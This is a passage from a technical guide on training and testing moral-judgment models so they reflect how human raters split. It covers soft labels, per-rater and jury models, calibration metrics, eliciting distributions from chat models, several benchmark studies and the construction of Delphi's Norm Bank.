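| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.027 | 0.296 | 0.570 | 0.760 |

Soft labels did best or tied for best in every column. They even beat majority labels at predicting the majority judgment, except with BERT, an older model, whose F1 fell slightly in both parts. Training on counts did badly on the stories, probably because a few very popular threads dominated. This problem didn't arise with the action pairs, where the number of judgments hardly varied.

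The improvements in cross-entropy are small, perhaps partly because Lourie and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model before comparing them. Temperature scaling corrects much of the overconfidence that majority labels cause, so a builder who skips it might see a bigger difference.

The Dirichlet-multinomial loss did no better than soft labels at predicting how raters split, so a builder who only needs the share of raters who give each judgment can use soft labels, which are simpler. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss is worthwhile if the model should also indicate when its predictions of people's judgments are uncertain, for instance so that someone can send those items to more raters.

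### The highest reachable score

A cross-entropy of 1.03 is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could go. Even a perfect model can't reach zero on items that divide people. Asking one person to do the task doesn't show the lowest possible value, because that person gives a single verdict rather than a distribution.

Lourie and colleagues therefore imagine an oracle that knows exactly what share of the community would choose each answer, but not which members will reply. They call their estimate of its score BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). They first fit a single Dirichlet distribution to the counts of the whole dataset, to estimate how divided its items typically are. For each item, they then add the observed counts to the fitted parameters. If the fitted parameters were (2, 1), the salesman's 7 and 3 would turn them into (9, 4), which puts the expected share for "not wrong"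 at around 0.69. They draw a plausible set of shares from this updated distribution, score it against the real answers as if a model had predicted it, and average the scores over thousands of draws.

On the test stories, the best RoBERTa model scored 1.030, compared with a BEST value of 0.742. Guessing all five verdicts equally would score 1.609, while giving every story the forum's overall shares, such as 54 percent for "the other person is wrong", should score roughly 1.13. The model did only slightly better than that, so it had learned little from reading the stories. On the action pairs it scored 0.566, much closer to the BEST value of 0.498. The researchers suggest that the models of 2020 struggled more with long, complicated stories than with basic moral judgments. Today's models read long texts far better, so the gap on the stories is mainly of historical interest.

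BEST also explains why people scored low on the stories, with an F1 of 0.490 compared with 0.707 for the oracle. A person who gives an honest verdict on a divisive story will often disagree with the majority, and this disagreement isn't a failure of moral understanding.

In simulations, the estimate of the best cross-entropy was within about 1 percent of the true value with just three raters per item. But the method assumes that raters answer independently. Forum members can read earlier comments before they vote, and an early comment could sway a whole thread. No model could predict that from the story alone, so even a perfect model may not reach 0.742.

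### A separate output for each rater

A soft label records that 30 percent of people object to the closed door, but not that Ruth, one of the raters, objects to every kind of brush-off. A model that predicts each rater's answer can learn Ruth's pattern, and the builder can still obtain a soft label by counting the predictions.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out another advantage. Different people usually judge different items, so majority labels can contradict one another even when every rater is consistent. If three lenient people judge the salesman item and three strict people judge one about a charity collector, the model learns that closing the door on a salesman is fine and closing it on a charity collector is wrong. It may then search for a moral difference between the two cases when only the raters differed.

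One solution uses a shared language model with a small output layer for each rater. If raters 2, 5 and 11 judged an item, only their three outputs contribute to the loss for that item. The shared part learns from everybody, so the predictions for each rater also draw on other people's answers.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled as hate speech or not, with about three raters per post. The most common answer across the 18 outputs predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each rater scored lower, at 53.5, because each was trained on only a fraction of the data. It also took 158 minutes, compared with 22 for the shared design. Disagreement among the 18 predicted answers tracked the raters' real disagreement better than the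 majority-label model's confidence did.

The per-rater model did less well on six emotions in Reddit comments, predicting the majority label worse than the ordinary model for four of them. Of the 82 raters, 29 had fewer than 1,000 answers in the training data, and some had never marked a particular emotion, so the model had no examples of them marking it. Without those 29 raters, the per-rater model did better on four emotions, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. The method's more consistent benefit was a better estimate of disagreement, and it can't be relied on to predict majority labels better.

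### Learning how raters differ

A rater's own output layer can be much smaller. *Learning Moral Diversity* tests two sizes on its collection of tweets, where 23 raters marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue or vice side of a moral value, such as care or harm, or neither. The smaller version computes one set of scores for the tweet and adds three numbers for each rater, one per answer:

score(answer, tweet, rater) = score(answer, tweet) + bias(answer, rater).

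That makes 69 numbers for all 23 people. On the salesman item, this model could represent Ruth as strict, but only by making her equally strict about everything. The larger version describes each tweet with 256 features and learns separate weights on them for each rater, so it could learn that Ruth is strict about brush-offs and relaxed about white lies.

The average F1 for predicting individual answers rose from 62.6 without rater information to 66.8 with the small version and 72.8 with the large one. The gain was biggest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9, and smallest for fairness, from 69.7 to 74.9. This is consistent with the raters agreeing less about purity, authority and loyalty than about care and fairness.

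Part of the improvement was inevitable, because a model that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong about somebody whenever raters disagree. The small version may also have learned less about morality than the name for its learned numbers, "annotator-specific features", suggests. When the researchers replaced those numbers with a simple measure of how often each rater used each answer, the model did about as well. Habit alone could produce that result if some raters mark moral content more readily than others. But the habits weren't uniform, since two raters leaned the same way on care and in opposite directions on fairness.

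The large version was substantially worse than an ordinary model at predicting the majority label. The researchers derived its prediction by averaging the outputs for all 23 raters on every tweet, including raters who had only labeled tweets on other topics. The 72.8 is also harder to interpret because raters labeled different topics, so some of what the model learned about a rater may be about the topics that person saw. A shared set of items would reduce both problems, especially if the builder also spreads the remaining topics among the raters.

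### Predicting a jury

Separate output layers become impractical with thousands of raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) modeled 17,280 raters with a method adapted from film recommendation systems. The data contained 107,620 social media comments, each with five toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. The model combines a representation of the comment with learned representations of the rater and of the rater's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. When a rater has given few answers, the model can use what it has learned from similar raters.

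For new comments, its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points per rating, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and individual identity for the rest.

The ordinary model was also less accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12 points compared with 0.87 for white raters. The jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.60, respectively. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, argues that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white, male perspective. The gap between Black and white raters fits that argument, but the ordinary model was less accurate for men than for women, which suggests that the views a model loses depend on who the raters are.

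To get a decision, the builder describes a jury of twelve by its members' characteristics. The program fills the seats at random with matching raters, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median. The spread among the juries shows how often a different set of people with the same characteristics would have reached a different decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analyzed 16 of the designs. On average, these juries reversed about 14 percent of the ordinary model's decisions. Pairs of raters had disagreed 46 percent of the time on the reversed comments and 37 percent on the others, so the choice of jury mattered more where raters were more divided. Choosing a jury is therefore also a way to steer a model's verdicts.

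The method can help even if the builder doesn't want to change whose views count. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, adding up the predictions for those ten people gave an average error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. With only ten raters, the result depends on who they are, and the jury model could take that into account.

The simulated jurors never discuss anything, so Talat and colleagues' objection to averaging moral opinions also applies here. Gordon and colleagues tested the method only on toxicity.

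### Putting a rater's past answers in the prompt

Large language models allow a simpler approach. The builder shows the model some of Ruth's earlier judgments, adds a new item and asks how she would answer. The system in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) does this for each rater with ten past answers, then turns the predictions into a soft label. The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) puts as many of the rater's past answers in the prompt as will fit. Before that, its developers trained the model on more than 40 other datasets with varied answers, then on the data for the task itself.

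Opt-ICL and DeMeVa both took part in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues organized and described. Teams could predict soft labels, individual raters' answers, or both. Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks and DeMeVa second. The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer or split. Lower scores are better, but the measures differ, so scores are comparable only within the same row and task.

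| Dataset | Number of raters | Soft labels: best system and baseline | Individual answers: best system and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.42 and 0.52 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.75 and 1.17 | 0.16 and 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.98 and 3.23 | 0.08 and 0.36 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.23 and 0.60 | 0.12 and 0.35 |

In the irony results, the best system predicted 71 percent of individual answers correctly, compared with 68 percent for the baseline. No other system was significantly better than the baseline on this measure. For the soft labels, a distance of 0.42 means the predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

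Much of the remaining error on divisive items could be due to chance in who answered, which no training method can remove. The irony items had only about five raters each. If exactly 70 percent of people would call a reply ironic, a model that predicted 70 percent would still miss the split among five random raters by an average of 17 points.

The much larger gains on paraphrase and inference come from datasets with just four raters, who judged every item and explained their answers in writing. The three leading systems all used these explanations. An ethics model could learn from raters' explanations of past judgments, but it would have none for a user's new question. On both datasets, a smaller model built on BERT best predicted individual answers, so a builder with detailed data on a few raters may not need a large model.

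The three best systems overall predicted individual raters' answers, then derived the soft labels from them. This is some evidence for modeling raters even when only the shares matter. But the team PromotionGo tied for first place on the irony soft labels without using rater information. It trained several models to reduce the distance used to score the competition, then averaged their predictions. A builder who needs only soft labels could reasonably try this first.

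Teams also tested which facts about a rater help predict that rater's judgments. In Opt-ICL, past answers helped a lot and demographic details made almost no difference. Another team trained a smaller model without putting past answers in a prompt, and found that nationality and ethnicity helped. Demographics may partly substitute for past answers, as they did for Gordon and colleagues.

None of the four datasets contains judgments of whether an action is right or wrong, so applying these results to moral judgment is an inference. It is plausible, because the raters in *Learning Moral Diversity* also differed in predictable ways. But Lourie and colleagues asked 1,000 additional people to judge the same 20 pairs of actions, then tried to explain each person's choices by their position on a few underlying dimensions, and much of the variation remained unexplained. Ruth's judgment of the salesman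 may therefore not predict her view of a quite different dilemma well enough for these methods to work.

### What per-rater models cost

These methods need many answers from each person, but in many crowdsourced datasets, a lot of raters each give only a few. The design by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues adds about 1,500 adjustable numbers to the model for every rater, and 20 answers are too few to set them reliably. The researchers suggest grouping raters who tend to agree and training one output per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up this idea. Grouping requires fewer answers per person, but somebody like Ruth may be placed with raters who are as strict as she is for different reasons.

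People's inconsistency also limits how well a model can predict their judgments. Even a model that knew everyone's usual answer would be wrong whenever someone gave a different one, as Boerstler and colleagues' participants sometimes did on controversial questions.

Most of the evidence concerns raters whose earlier judgments were available to the model. Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how the systems would handle new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A company with users in another country would face that problem. It could ask some of those users to judge a few items first and include their answers in the prompt. Guessing from demographics takes less effort but is less accurate, as the error of 0.81 for Gordon's group-only model suggests.

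Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that a builder with an output for each rater could also be tempted to improve the majority predictions by giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the majority. Ruth's output would be among the first given less weight, and the model would then represent dissenters less well than one trained on plain majority labels.

Privacy is the hardest risk to control with a per-rater model. The model is a profile of a person's moral views, and it can guess their answers to questions they never agreed to answer, such as an item about abortion that they skipped. Gordon and colleagues point out that attackers could also recover sensitive details, such as a rater's sexual orientation, by linking the data to other records. They recommend warning raters of this risk when collecting the data, and suggest that future work use differential privacy, which adds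 random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person.

Putting a rater's past answers in a prompt avoids storing a profile of that rater inside the model, but it sends the raw answers to whoever runs the model. Before recruiting anyone, the builder should decide whether the project needs to predict individuals. If it does, the builder should state this plainly in the consent form, and can release a model that gives only pooled results, keeping the rater-specific parts private.

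## Testing whether a model matches the human split

A model that has learned from split judgments should give "not wrong" a probability near 0.7 on the salesman item. However, the most common test of a model's probabilities can rank a model that matches the human split exactly below one that puts all its probability on the majority answer.

### How a perfect prediction can look miscalibrated

Scoring a model against majority labels can make it look badly underconfident even when it matches the human split exactly. Suppose 70 percent of people call each of ten acts wrong, and a model assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.7 each time. The majority label is "wrong" for all ten acts, so the model's top answer is always scored as correct, but its confidence is only 70 percent.

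The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where *n* is the number of predictions in the group and *N* is the total. The ten acts form one group, so the error is |1.0 − 0.7| = 0.3. The model could reduce it to zero by calling every act wrong with certainty, and would then be 30 points off on every act.

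Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found the same problem in real data. They used natural language inference items that had divided earlier raters, each with 100 new votes. A predictor that copied the observed vote shares had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, trained in the ordinary way, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the predictor that matched the votes exactly.

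Scoring against individual votes instead of majority labels solves part of the problem. On the ten acts, 70 percent of votes are "wrong", which matches the model's confidence. But ECE averages over groups of items. If 90 percent of votes were "wrong" on five of the acts and 50 percent on the other five, a model that gave 0.7 every time would have an ECE of zero despite being 20 points off on every act. The tester has to compare the model's probability with the human split on each item.

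### Measuring the distance between two splits

Total variation distance adds up the differences between two sets of shares and halves the total:

TVD = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

where *p*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it. Suppose 60 percent of people would give a kidney to patient A, 25 percent would give it to patient B, and 15 percent would flip a coin. If a model's probabilities are 95, 5 and 0 percent, the differences are 35, 20 and 15 points, and the distance is 0.35. In other words, 35 percent of the people would have to change their answers to match the model. With only two answers, the distance is just the difference in the share for either one.

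Cross-entropy, the loss used in training, also works as a test score. It is easier to interpret if you subtract its lowest possible value, which is 0.61 on the salesman item.

| Model's probability of "not wrong" (people: 0.70) | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The last two predictions are equally far from 0.70, but cross-entropy penalizes the overconfident one far more. The prediction of 0.41 gets the majority wrong, so a tester who cares about that should also report majority accuracy.

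Total variation distance can mislead when there are very few raters. If one random person judges the salesman item, a model that predicts the true share, 0.7, will be off by 0.42 on average, while a model that predicts 1.0 will be off by only 0.30, so the distance rewards certainty, as majority labels do. Average cross-entropy is lowest at the true share however many people answer, which makes it safer for items with few raters. With 100 votes per item, as Baan and colleagues had, the distance works well and is much easier to explain than cross-entropy.

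Some builders mainly want to know which items will divide people, perhaps to send those items to a human reviewer. For this purpose, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also measures whether the model's predicted disagreement rises and falls with the real disagreement. This measure can't replace the distance between the predicted and human splits, because a model that predicts 20 percent of raters will call an act wrong, when 80 percent do, gets the amount of disagreement right but the majority wrong.

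### What temperature scaling can fix

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with a single constant, usually chosen on held-out data. A constant of 2 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91, and one of about 5.4 turns it into 0.70. The larger constant would correct the model's prediction for the salesman item. But if the model also gives a probability of 0.99 that kicking a dog is wrong, the same constant lowers that to 0.70, although hardly anybody disagrees that it's wrong. Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it doesn't identify which items divide people.

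Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human split only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched people almost exactly. The researchers had chosen the temperature on the test data to give the method its best chance.

### Three ways to get a split from a chat model

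A dedicated ethics model outputs a probability for each answer, but a chat model normally writes a single verdict. The tester therefore has to get a distribution from the chat model some other way.

One way to measure the model's split is to read the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens, such as "A" for "wrong" and "B" for "not wrong". This takes one query and involves no sampling error, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. They also mean little if the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

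Another way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its verdicts. This shows what users would receive, though ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each verdict. The option that takes the least compute is to ask the model directly, "What percentage of people would say this was wrong?"

Different ways of getting a distribution from the same model can give very different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads were far from the stated bias. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

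The researchers then asked models to predict how groups of people answered opinion surveys and rated books. These are GPT-4's average distances from the real answers:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.23 |
| A string of 30 simulated answers | 0.28 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.27 |
| Token probabilities | 0.55 |
| Equal probability for every option, without a model | 0.36 |

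The raw token probabilities were worse than using no model. Some of the error in the 30 simulated answers is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.12 on average. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages because of these results.

Ni and colleagues also favor percentages. They compared percentages with repeated sampling on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, and percentages came closer to the human split in over 90 percent of 120 comparisons. Repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, and a model that always gives the majority's answer is following that instruction.

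The choice also depends on what the test is for. A model might tell every user that closing the door was fine and still estimate correctly that 30 percent of people would object. Its percentages show how well it predicts people's judgments, while its repeated verdicts show how it behaves when someone asks for moral advice. A builder should test whichever output users will see.

Reasoning doesn't reliably help a model predict how people split. Ni and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and related models, whose training rewarded correct answers to problems such as mathematics and code. On the items that divided people most, these models predicted the split better than comparable chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70 percent of comparisons. In the 40 examples the researchers read, R1's output usually treated the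 labeling guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way. Most leading models now have some training of this kind, so the test is worth repeating on them.

The study also shows why a test shouldn't consist only of divisive items. On the most divisive chatbot preferences, a small model trained on human shares was off by 9 points, compared with 18 for the best large model. But on a random sample of preferences, the small model's predicted disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the real disagreement. It had probably learned to predict a nearly even split every time, which works well on items selected for having one.

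### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Of these studies, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* has the largest direct test of whether a model matches the human split. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments from the Reddit forum that also supplied *Scruples*. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and their direct replies, then kept only replies that said the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong.

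Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, so they might have memorized these threads. Their judgments also tend to favor the narrator. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's characteristic language. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling resembled a post from that forum, and kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that it never flagged. To check that the retellings preserved the story, they had one group of people read the originals and another read the retellings, then asked both groups about the narrator, the issue and the disputed action. The groups' answers agreed 86 to 92 percent of the time.

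The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the share of model and human verdicts that found the behavior acceptable. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that drew its answers from several models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. The models did well when people largely agreed, but when people were most divided, the gap rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

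The first version of the paper lists almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five consensus bands, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0. A program that answered "50 percent" to every dilemma would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25, the same as the GPT models. So would a program that always gave the majority's verdict with certainty. In the most divided band, the "50 percent" program couldn't be off by more than 0.10, so it would easily beat every model.

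Even a perfect model wouldn't have a gap of zero. With about 32 human judgments and 32 model answers per dilemma, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.08. The researchers report the same gap for Dynamic Moral Profiling, their method of steering a model with human values. All these estimates are rough. The bands hold 323 or 324 dilemmas each, so the researchers probably chose the dilemmas or the boundaries to make the bands equal in size.

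Sampling temperature also affects the gap. According to the first version, GPT-4o-mini's gap was 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 0.34 at 0, where a model gives its most likely answer almost every time. Giving the models a forum user's age and gender didn't help. The panel's lead may come from disagreement among its members rather than from any one model's ability to predict human disagreement. Combining several models that each give a confident but different verdict also produces a split.

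Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Forum members judged whether the narrator was in the wrong, in the forum's cruder terms, while the models classified the behavior as "morally acceptable" or not. People can think someone behaved like a jerk without finding the act morally unacceptable. Forum members also read the original posts and could see one another's replies. The first version of the paper reports that 63 percent of comments cleared the narrator and 27 percent blamed the narrator, but the published version reverses the figures. The first version is more plausible, since *Scruples* also found far more verdicts against the other person than against the narrator.

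The researchers also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and sort them into 60 categories, and five people reviewed the result. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while the people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models mostly overused values that people also cite often. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the people's. Some difference is to be expected, because the human explanations came from dozens of people with different habits of speech and the rest came from a handful of models.

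### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that researchers had already put to people. In each question, two patients need the same kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

The less common answer made up 17.3 percent of people's choices, but only 0.2 to 6.2 percent of the models' choices, depending on the model. The models usually agreed with the majority when patients differed only in age or drinking. They agreed less often when patients differed in their number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer dependents.

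A second experiment compared eight kinds of patient, using answers from 289 people. They generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A model can therefore match people's preferences on each factor and still choose differently when the factors conflict.

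Models also did well on the easy questions from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where over 90 percent of people typically agreed. On several of the controversial questions, most models chose the patient that only a minority of people chose.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with hundreds of people because a hospital or company would use one model for many decisions, so its answers would replace those of many different people. This is a good reason to measure the model's repeated answers, but it doesn't show that the model is less open-minded than any one person. A single person asked the same question 60 times would mostly repeat the same answer, as Boerstler's participants did.

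The researchers then added an option to flip a coin. People chose it regularly across the questions, but most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but indecision stayed rare. But a coin flip doesn't always express uncertainty. In the Penn State article *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may choose it to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

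Training on human decisions narrowed the gap. Dickerson and colleagues collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four small open models on 30 decisions per person (3,960 in all), and tested them on the other ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58 percent of decisions correctly before training and 77 percent after. When a coin flip was also an option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well, at 78 and 64 percent, so a builder with only three facts per patient doesn't need a language model.

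Before training, none of the four models ever chose the coin flip. Afterward, they chose it fairly often, but over 60 percent of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75 percent of the people's coin flips. The researchers suggest training on the share of people who made each choice, as with soft labels. They measured success by accuracy on individual decisions, so the improvement doesn't show how closely the trained models matched the overall split.

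### Small changes in wording

A model can also match people on familiar items because its training data contained those items or very similar ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tests this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The researchers reworded each scenario slightly to change its meaning, as in the pair about shaming or shaving an elder. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

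The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new ones. When the wording changed, people's mean ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. Ratings from Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, moved by 1.25.

For example, people rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 on average. When the prisoners were *rightfully* convicted, the average fell to −1.35. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

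The newest of these models date from 2024, and current models may well detect such changes. Some of the new scenarios are also odd, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. But the test is easy to run, and it can reveal a problem that a high correlation on familiar items would hide.

Correlation also hides differences in the strength and spread of the ratings. People rated closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor −2.36 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.78. GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over ten attempts. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, argues that a single agreement score can hide two failures in models used as judges: considering the wrong moral concerns, and reacting too strongly or too weakly to the right ones.

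### Matching verdicts with different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026), the leading models usually matched people's verdicts but often gave different reasons. Machidon and colleagues found the clearest difference in items where someone gives an excuse for not doing something. In one, a person asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car."

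All the raters and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three raters labeled it irrelevant to paying the toll, but every model labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, in 38 percent of cases, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57 percent. Those models' answers also mentioned broken promises much less often than people's did.

The models may have read the category "morally wrong" as a description of the whole situation, which does involve a stolen car. Rewording the item so that the driver had borrowed the car could help settle this, because the excuse would be just as irrelevant but would no longer involve a crime. If a model then accepts the excuse, it was responding to the theft, and its earlier agreement with people was partly luck.

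The study used only five raters, all from a broadly Central European background, so the reasons they gave may not be typical. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its verdict. They are still useful for choosing which details to change in a follow-up test.

The reasons a model gives also depend on how the tester asks. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. The models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 percent against these checklists. When asked to write their own checklists, the models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points.

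This suggests that a short explanation can understate the range of considerations a model can identify, which may also explain some of the narrowness in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 percent, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing many considerations may be fairly easy, and it doesn't show that a model weighs them as people do.

### A test protocol

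The test should use items that are neither in the training data nor near-copies of items in it. Some should be a random sample of the questions users are likely to ask, and others should be chosen because they divide people. The tester should report results for the two sets separately. People and models should get the same text, question and answer options. If users will write in several languages, the test should cover those languages, since van Duijn and colleagues report that models' moral judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others.

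The raters should also be new. In the kidney study, the same 132 people made both the training and test decisions, so the results don't show how well the models would predict anyone else's. With about 100 new raters per item, the tester can randomly split them into two groups of 50, then use one group's answers to determine each item's consensus level and the other's to score the model. Using the same answers for both would exaggerate how divisive some items are, because a few items always look evenly split by chance.

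The two halves also show how much error comes from the choice of raters. On an item that divides the public 70 to 30, two random groups of 50 will differ by about 7 points on average, so no model can be expected to match either group perfectly. This limit is called a noise ceiling, and the BEST estimate from *Scruples* serves the same purpose. Baan and colleagues estimated theirs by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treating them as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than the human sample's, even after temperature scaling.

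The tester should report results by consensus level, because a single average would hide the items where models do worst. The table gives the total variation distance that three simple predictors would get when scored against 50 raters. The perfect predictor predicts the true share, and the predictor in the last column always gives the majority's verdict with certainty.

| Public's consensus level | Perfect predictor | Always "50 percent" | Certain of the majority's verdict |
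|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A useful model should come close to the perfect predictor in every row. A model that does well only in the top row may be predicting an even split for everything, and one that does well only in the bottom row may be ignoring dissent.

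The tester should then reword the items, making some changes that ought to matter, such as replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully", and some that ought not to, such as swapping the order of the answers. New raters should judge the reworded items too, because the tester could be wrong about which changes ought to matter. The model passes if its split moves in the same direction as the human split and by about the same amount.

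To check for memorization, the tester can compare the model's results on published and unpublished items of similar difficulty and consensus level. A much better score on the published items suggests that the model was trained on them or on discussion of them. The tester can also give the model the first half of a published story and ask it to write the rest. The filter in the Moral Dilemma Dataset is weaker evidence, because it used GPT-4o-mini only to check whether a retelling resembled a forum post, and a model can memorize a thread but fail to identify its style.

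The tester should save the exact prompts, the model version, the sampling temperature and every answer. Providers often replace the model behind a service, and without these records nobody can tell whether a later change in the score comes from the new model or from a different way of asking.

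## Delphi, an ethics model trained on 1.7 million pooled judgments

Delphi is older than most of these tests, but Jiang and colleagues described its data, training and failures in unusual detail. Readers can therefore trace a judgment from the person who gave it to the answer a user received, and see what happened to disagreement among raters along the way.

### How four datasets became one

Almost all of the Norm Bank's 1,670,620 examples come from four earlier datasets that crowd workers had labeled. The Delphi team collected no new judgments for it.

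| Source | What the workers did | Items | Versions of each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote rules of thumb and classed actions as good, discretionary or bad | 243,000 | 6 | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Wrote a moral and an immoral action to fit a given rule | 24,000 | 6 | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judged whether social media posts were offensive or lewd | 14,000 | 2 | 28,242 |
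| ETHICS, short scenarios | Wrote clear-cut cases, which other workers relabeled | 10,500 | 2 | 20,948 |

The item counts are estimates, found by dividing the number of examples by the number of versions. The other 28,296 examples are comparisons of two actions from *Scruples*. The team left them out of its main tests.

Social Chemistry supplies 87 percent of the Norm Bank. Its workers read situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short stories, then wrote rules such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Suppose Ruth had been one of them, and had written, "It's rude to close the door on a salesman before he has spoken." The team's templates would turn her rule into six examples:

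- the action alone, with the answer "It's rude"
- the action as a question, with the same answer
- the action together with the situation that prompted the rule
- that longer description as a question
- the whole rule, with the answer "Yes, it's rude"
- a reversed rule, "It's okay to close the door on a salesman," with the answer "No, it's rude"

The team also varied the grammar, punctuation and capitalization so that Delphi could handle untidily written questions. The Norm Bank would then contain Ruth's opinion six times and none of the other nine raters' opinions.

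Some of the other labels are hardly moral judgments. Moral Stories workers were asked to write an immoral action, so the label "bad" comes from their instructions. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, workers marked posts as offensive, and the Delphi team converted this into the judgment that posting them is bad. For all three smaller sources, the team produced the wording of the answers, such as "It's good," from the labels.

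### Where the disagreement went

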